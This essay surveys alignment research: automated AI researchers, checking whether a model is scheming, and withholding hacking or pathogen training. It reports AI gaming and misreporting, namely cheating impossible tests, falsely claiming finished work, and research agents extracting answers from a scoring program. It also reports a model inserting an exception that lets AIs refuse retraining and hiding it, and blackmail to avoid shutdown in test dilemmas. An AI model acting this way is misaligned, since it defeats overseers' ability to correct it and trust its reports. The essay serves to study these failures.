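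Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on how people can check the result, regardless of how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because observations could test it. Questions can also become testable. Researchers could once only argue about whether AI systems would deceive their developers, but now they run experiments on it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make an unwanted trait more common, a question people had mostly just debated.

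Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies will pay to solve the problem of hard-to-verify tasks in capabilities research and in fields such as biology, since their solutions should help with alignment too. But that help may not be enough, because a company can start again after a mistake ruins a training run, whereas a mistake in the case for an AI's safety may leave no second chance. The help may also come too late if companies put nearly all their AI labour into AI research during a period of very fast progress and leave biology until afterwards. Or they might train a model on checkable tasks until it was capable enough to handle everything else, and Carlsmith thinks a model that capable would be more likely to work against them. Methods developed for laboratory science may also do little for the conceptual part of alignment research, the part that worries him most.

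### Why a safety verdict is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues explain how automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI to study the next. Before it uses a new model, the company needs an estimate of how likely that model is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim. Their argument runs as follows:

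1. Nobody can safely observe what a very capable AI would do with a real chance to cause serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real case.
2. Somebody must combine many such results into one estimate. The results share assumptions and methods, so if one is misleading, others may be misleading for the same reason.
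3. Human judgement is unreliable at both of these tasks. An AI trained on human approval will learn to repeat the mistakes people make.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. In this case, the company might discover its mistake only after it had put a dangerous AI to use.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in an AI's work. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some errors will be unlike those a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Reviewers may hurry if agents produce far more work than people can read, and some arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow.

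Current models already misreport difficult work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of attempts. Testers could recognise these claims as false because they knew that no honest solution existed, but they would not know whether an open question in alignment had one.

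Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes a small case from alignment work. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept retraining, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception that let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. In later tests, the model never consented to objectionable retraining, and Claude didn't admit adding the exception until pressed for an explanation. This is one user's anecdote, and it doesn't establish why Claude added the exception. But Lundqvist looked for an error because the experiment had failed, and an error that made the experiment seem to succeed might have gone unnoticed.

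### Ten reassuring studies

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming but may all depend on the same theory of how models behave. They give no numbers, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose that before any research, there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming passes every study. Each study has a 50% chance of catching a scheming model if the study's main assumption is true, and no chance otherwise. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. A scheming model therefore passes any single study with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

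If the ten studies depend on ten unrelated assumptions, the chance that a scheming model passes them all is:

0.55^10 ≈ 0.0025

If they all depend on the same assumption, the chance is:

0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

Call this chance m. Because the two possibilities started out equally likely, the probability that a model is scheming after it has passed everything is m / (1 + m). If the studies rest on separate assumptions, this is about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. If they share an assumption, it is about 9.2%, or 1 in 11. An analyst who wrongly treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of 36, even if each study's stated uncertainty was correct.

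More studies of the same kind would hardly help. Even a thousand would leave the risk at 9.1%, because they would all fail if the assumption were false. Testing the assumption itself would cut the risk to about 1.1% if it raised confidence in the assumption from 90% to 99%. AI's ability to produce many studies with little effort is therefore much less useful than it seems unless somebody works out what the studies have in common. Copies of one model are also likely to share mistakes.

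A company could instead base its decision on a few key studies, which would make the links between them easier to trace. It would then have to trust whoever chose the studies. If an AI chose them, the company would be relying on the judgement it was trying to check.

### A test nobody can safely run

Researchers can eventually use benchmarks or profits to test an idea for making AI more capable, while the direct test of an alignment idea would be to release a very powerful AI. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that capabilities research may well produce a dangerous AI, but that collecting feedback on this research is reasonably safe, whereas collecting the most direct feedback on alignment research is itself dangerous.

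How much this matters depends partly on how well results from today's models apply to stronger ones. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a company can try its methods on a model it can still control and expect most of them to work on the next. If capabilities jump, the earlier results may be a poor guide. One reader of the note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and that more frequent releases have made each step smaller. This is encouraging, but a steady rise in general ability can still take a model past an important threshold all at once, as may have happened on AISI's Zero Energy network.

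Researchers hope to make these judgements easier by dividing a hard question into smaller ones, or by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still depend on disputed judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a weak model is to a strong one. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine answers that are uncertain and linked, as in the ten studies. Another reader of the note imagined giving each part of a safety argument to a different expert, with a mathematician checking the proofs and engineers checking the design, but would not "bet the world on it".

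### What favours alignment research

Alignment researchers have some advantages over other scientists. Carlsmith notes that they can look inside a model, change its parts, rerun an experiment whenever they like, and get results at computer speed. A neuroscientist can do very little of this with a living brain. Alignment experiments also often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, so the shortage of full-scale training runs holds alignment researchers back less. They would lose this computing advantage if they had to test many ways of pretraining a model from scratch.

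People also notice many failures before they become catastrophic, but they may not know how to fix them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents of summer 2026 partly to two alignment problems that the company had already described in documents about earlier models, so fixing these problems was evidently harder than spotting them.

A company that fails to make a model more capable loses some time and money and can try again. Alignment researchers can also try again while models are weak enough for people to contain the damage. Anthropic, for example, studied the summer's failures and changed its practices. Researchers will no longer be able to retry if a model becomes so capable that a single failure could put it beyond human control.

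Carlsmith's most hopeful argument is that AI systems could do an enormous amount of experimental alignment work first, and that this would help people judge the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also ask physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent results in that field with help from an AI that hadn't seen them. A method that worked in these tests would be more likely to work on questions whose answers nobody knows. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

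### AI agents that do alignment research

The agents that closed 97% of a performance gap for Anthropic were working on an alignment problem: how people could train an AI that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model to stand in for the people. It labelled pairs of chat replies according to which one a person would prefer, and it made many mistakes. The agents had to train a larger model that would do well despite these faulty labels. They tried to raise this score:

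performance gap recovered = (trained model's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − small model's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if all the labels had been correct. The two researchers whose result the agents beat had adjusted four existing methods. The nine agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, each began with a different research direction and shared results on a forum. When Wen and colleagues did not assign directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly.

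The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the programming data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They retrained models from many random starting points and kept those that happened to score highest. They extracted correct answers from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Nobody on the team had foreseen these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only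 when the limit was extremely strict.

Wen and colleagues could recognise the tricks because people had designed the score and knew what an honest solution would look like. Bowkis and colleagues expect that AI agents will eventually design the scores too. A flaw in an AI-designed score would be harder to spot and would affect all the research that used it.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten faults that public benchmarks measure, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours training small open-weight models, with each attempt taking about 30 minutes. The agents never saw the test questions, and their score rose only if a method improved every benchmark in a set. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved a benchmark the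 agents did not know about. The selected methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the safety researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

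The improvements may have made the models worse at following instructions. The best methods lowered their scores for this in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The experiment's check for lost abilities missed these drops because it was too small to reliably detect falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Cheating was less of a problem than in the earlier experiment. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and most of those agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

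In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test resembles the plan for each generation of AI to prepare the next. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

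Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities even if this kind of research continues to work. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test. But some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and testing each fix would then take days too.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

A better score makes people safer only if the good behaviour carries over to situations that nobody tested. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the training answers also gave ethical reasons for the AI's choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and more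 data of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

Training on examples that resembled the test suppressed the misbehaviour that the test measures but did not reduce it in separate audits, so a low score no longer indicated that the model was safe. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked the AI for advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they reduced misbehaviour on it as much as a test-like dataset 28 times the size. They also produced the best overall result on a broader audit.

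Alignment training can carry over surprisingly far. But the researchers found the successful method by comparing many variants. They could do this because they had an independent audit and the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. They don't know whether the method will keep working on more capable models.

Other research suggests that developers have a poor understanding of how models pick up bad behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind report that the obvious precaution of deleting training examples that show an unwanted trait often works badly. In one case, Gemini had learned from another model's example answers to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario. Having a different model answer certain questions removed the blackmail, but deleting those questions did not. The researchers don't know which features of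 the remaining data pass the behaviour on.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is also less encouraging than Anthropic's work from May. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team has moved from long-term research towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Alignment researchers may therefore lose some of the feedback they now have as models become more capable.

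### Which parts fall furthest behind?

The evidence supports different answers for different parts of the work. Nobody has measured these delays, so the last column is a judgement.

| Part of alignment research | Available feedback | Delay compared with capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a fault that has a good test | A score within minutes or hours | About the same |
| Experiments on how models learn and behave | Results that people have to interpret | About the same, or less where experiments are cheap |
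| Finding unknown faults, or faults that appear only in long tasks | No score until somebody knows what to look for | More |
| Judging whether a much more capable AI is safe | No safe direct test | Much more |

The effect on safety depends on the danger. Developers can work mostly with measurable faults to make a model refuse to help a human hacker, and AI can speed up that work as well as hacking. Preventing an AI from patiently taking power also requires judging how it would behave if it had the chance. That danger may also arrive late because it depends on strategic skill, so a long delay in the safety work would not necessarily leave it further behind.

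However, AI could become good at strategy before anyone measures this ability. A model could also be safe without anyone confirming it, but people would have no good reason to trust it with more power. Hard-to-verify tasks can therefore hold back safety work even when alignment methods are good enough, because people also need evidence that the methods work.

Faster experimental work might shorten this delay. If Carlsmith is right, AI agents that quickly reduce measurable faults could soon help people find better ways to make the harder judgements. But the same agents could produce thousands of reassuring studies that all depend on one untested assumption, if Bowkis and colleagues are right.

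## Could developers slow dangerous skills by not training for them?

Developers can probably delay skills that depend on special data, such as knowledge of particular pathogens, by keeping that data out of training. Withholding training delays hacking much less, because a model that improves at programming tends to improve at hacking too. Anthropic deliberately did not train Claude Opus 5 on hacking tasks, yet the model wrote working exploits for Firefox about six times as often as its predecessor.

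The idea is attractive because developers can choose which skills to delay. If they hold back only dangerous ones, most safety work can continue at its old pace, whereas a natural bottleneck could also slow safety work. Computer security is an exception because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

### Where a developer can hold back

A developer can abstain at four points:

1. Training text. It removes hazardous documents before the model learns to predict text.
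2. Training environments. It does not build or buy tasks and verifiers that reward hazardous skills, such as breaking into a network.
3. Evaluations. It uses tests of dangerous skills only to measure a model, never as practice material or as a guide to what to train next.
4. Tools. It does not give other developers its hazardous environments, verifiers or records of successful attacks.

Most current safeguards instead teach a finished model to refuse harmful requests, or block those requests. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing misuse, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that removing a dangerous skill entirely would be ideal, but that nobody had found a reliable way to do it and that it might damage too many useful skills. They meant removing a skill the model already has, whereas abstaining tries to avoid the problem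 by never teaching the skill.

A refusal leaves the skill in place, so someone who tricks the model or retrains a downloaded copy can still use it. But a company can lift the refusal for people it trusts, which would not help them if the model had never learned the skill. For example, Anthropic blocks Opus 5 from writing exploits for most users but removes some of its blocks for verified security professionals.

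### What developers and suppliers have done

Anthropic became more cautious about hacking within a year. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) described how a small team had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws, while avoiding skills that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. Anthropic argued that defenders urgently needed help and should not have to wait for it to come as a by-product of general progress.

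Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills, which means reducing them more than its other skills. By July, *Introducing Claude Opus 5* stated that Anthropic had intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hacking tasks.

The Opus 4.7 experiment may have worked for a while. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz read the company's results as showing that Opus 4.7 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though more capable overall. But Opus 4.7 often gave up early on ExploitGym, so the experiment may have made it less persistent without removing much of its knowledge.

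Developers have revealed less about the text they remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked at several statements from developers about their filtering and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how well the filtering had worked.

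Meanwhile, other companies sell environments where AI models can practise hacking. Bugcrowd says it builds them for some of the leading AI developers, using real flaws in open-source software. Its five sets of tasks teach models to find flaws, trigger them, take control of the program, patch the flaws, and check new code for similar ones. Bugcrowd does not name its customers or say which sets they buy, so outsiders cannot tell whether they mainly want attack or defence skills. Some may be training models only to find and patch flaws.

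### Does filtering keep knowledge out?

In one of the largest open experiments on filtering training data, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which excluded about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones. This review used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

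The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred.

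That retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data would be the bigger obstacle. The project that produced their retraining text spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. These difficulties would stop many individuals, but probably not a state.

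Developers can also filter training data more precisely, by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field, because their models were too small to show dangerous skills. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. The model trained without the individual words and phrases did about as well as guessing on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

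The factor of 7,000 shows how little medicine the model learned from its training text. Teaching it medicine afterwards can still be cheap, because it already knows the language and much of the related science. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text a model with about a billion parameters needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
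|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 100,000 tokens |
| Removing documents, then suppressing what the model still knew | 150,000 tokens |
| Removing words and phrases | 230,000 tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine throughout training | 2.09 million tokens |

For the last method, the researchers interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical documents. Catching up then took about 20 times as much training as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. But that was still only two million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text in the original training. The method also damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject to medicine, more than its general knowledge.

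These figures seem to contradict the resistance to 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues found, probably because the two teams measured different things. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which helps it predict the next word, long before it can answer questions about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also let the attacker choose the most efficient training settings. Neither team tested a model close to the best available, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts.

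Filtering has another limit that retraining tests don't show, which is that someone who already has the right papers can give them to the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage about as well as an unfiltered model could. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and many of the novices in the laboratory trial didn't know.

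### What happened when Anthropic left out hacking

Opus 5 is the best public test of whether a developer can limit a model's hacking skill by not training for it. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, which also wasn't trained for hacking, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for hacking at the time. The figures come from the document Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
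|---|---|---|---|
| Share of about 830 software targets where it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on the same targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full control of Chrome's code engine in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

If Anthropic's account is right, general progress without hacking practice explains the difference between the first two columns. It raised the model's count of Firefox exploits from 22 to 131 and brought its ability to find flaws almost to the level of Mythos 5.

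The difference between the last two columns is more encouraging. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at AI research and many other tasks but was clearly worse at writing exploits. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this partly to the lack of training for that skill. Lack of persistence seems to explain little of the gap, since when testers told Opus 5 to keep trying on the Chrome test, the average number of stages it completed rose only from 9.6 to 10.1 out of 16.

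But the two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview had no hacking training either. If the same is true of Mythos 5, the gap must have another cause, such as model size. The gap also disappeared in some tests: AISI found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small simulated networks. That early version completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

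### Which skills need special training?

The two sets of results suggest that not training for a skill works best when the skill depends on material that the model gets from no other source. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

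Biology has the clearest examples of information that developers could leave out of training. Facts about how particular pathogens spread appear in relatively few papers. Experimental measurements are an even better example, because a model can't make up for missing results by becoming better at programming. If laboratories never published measurements of what makes a dangerous virus more harmful, no outside developer could train on them, including developers of open-weight models. General laboratory advice is harder to withhold because the same methods appear throughout ordinary biology.

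Not training models to hack might delay their ability to carry out the last steps of an exploit, but not their ability to find flaws. AI research is an even worse candidate for this approach because its checkable parts are mostly programming, a skill developers want for building their next models. Amodei assumes that models will learn to do AI research, and his proposed waiting period would restrict how companies use them.

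Persuasion also seems to need little specialised training. Training on persuasion data barely improved models that developers had already trained extensively, so a developer that refused to use such data would give up little persuasive skill. The developer could still promise not to reward a chatbot for changing people's political views, which might prevent more specialised systems, but shops would still want to train chatbots to sell.

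Strategy has the same commercial problem on a larger scale, because a company that wants AI to run businesses cannot leave out planning, negotiation and competition. Developers could more realistically make a narrower promise not to build training environments that reward a model for deceiving people or hiding from its supervisors. The main reason to promise this is that rewarding deception thousands of times could make a model more inclined to deceive when nobody asks it to. The promise would not remove the ability to deceive, since just telling models to deceive helped them in the conquest game.

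### What defenders and evaluators would lose

Opus 5 suits defenders fairly well because it can help them find flaws and gives less help with attacks. But defenders also use working exploits, and the more completely a developer withholds the skill of writing them, the more of that work people must do themselves.

A company that filters hazardous knowledge out of its training data may still be able to make that knowledge available to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping it in a separate database that the model can consult only for those users. This could work because of a weakness they found in filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use information someone gives it. The approach works only while the company controls access to the model, so it does not help with models that anyone can download.

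Evaluators need verifiers to find out whether a skill is missing. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join them into complete attacks. A test that only checked whether the model could find flaws would have missed this ability.

Any such test can also serve as training. Bugcrowd presents ExploitBench, which supplied the Chrome results in the table, and its own training business as parts of one effort: "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." The benchmark is publicly available, along with records of most models' attempts. Brumley says its designers withheld the records of Mythos Preview's attempts, partly because they contained new working exploits.

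Evaluators can reduce this risk because measuring a skill takes far fewer tasks than teaching it. The number of flaws in ExploitBench is a tiny fraction of the number of environments that Bugcrowd supplies to some customers each month. Evaluators can also keep their tasks private, as Irregular does with the multi-stage attacks in the table. But private tests do not measure how quickly a model would learn the skill if someone retrained it. Finding that out requires training a copy on hazardous tasks, so a developer that never did such training would not know how close its model was to being dangerous.

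### Competitors who keep training

The danger arrives when the first developer's model becomes usable for harm, so one company's restraint may buy little time. Suppose developer A would reach a dangerous level of skill in month 14, or in month 20 if it abstained. If developer B reaches it in month 15, A's restraint delays the danger by one month. If B also abstains and gets there in month 21, the delay is six months. (These numbers are invented.)

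Hacking in 2026 looked more like the first case. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI notes that some people considered the two equal on a range of hacking benchmarks. Not training a widely sold model for dangerous skills can still reduce harm, even if other developers have stronger models, as long as those developers restrict access to them.

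An agreement between developers not to train for dangerous skills would be difficult to enforce, because outsiders cannot see what goes into a model and can infer little from its results. For example, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, but Anthropic has said the opposite, and nobody outside the company can tell which is true. A developer that doubted a rival's promise would have less reason to keep its own. Inspectors would need access to training records, including the list of environments and the computing used for each.

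Suppliers of training environments might be easier to watch than developers. A government could require suppliers to record who buys environments that reward taking control of a program, or to sell them only to companies with good security. But suppliers earn more by selling widely, and a developer can build its own environments from published flaws in open-source software. This gets cheaper every year as AI gets better at programming.

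Even if every leading company chose not to train its models to hack, someone could download an open-weight model that was already good at programming and train it on hacking tasks, some of them from public benchmarks. The companies' restraint would then delay the danger only until open-weight models had caught up in general skill and somebody had paid for the extra training.

### What would show that it had worked?

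A low score in one released model is weak evidence, as the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 shows. A developer could get much better evidence by taking two copies of the same partly trained model, training one in hazardous environments, giving the other the same amount of practice at ordinary programming, and comparing them on private hacking tests. Both copies would have to stay on isolated computers, because one would have been deliberately trained to hack.

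The developer would then train the copy that had no hacking practice and record how much practice it needed to catch up with the other copy. If a few hours were enough, withholding the practice would have protected people only from those who could not retrain the model. The developer would also need to test later generations that still had no hazardous training and count the months until one matched the copy originally trained to hack. That count would measure the delay for one developer, but the delay for the world would be shorter if a competitor reached the same level sooner.

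Leaving out one narrow skill would be safer than leaving out a whole field. For example, a developer could train a model on many kinds of security work but nothing involving web browsers, then test it on browsers. If it did almost as well as a model trained on them, leaving out a narrow skill would not be enough, and the developer would have to give up much more of the useful training to get any delay.
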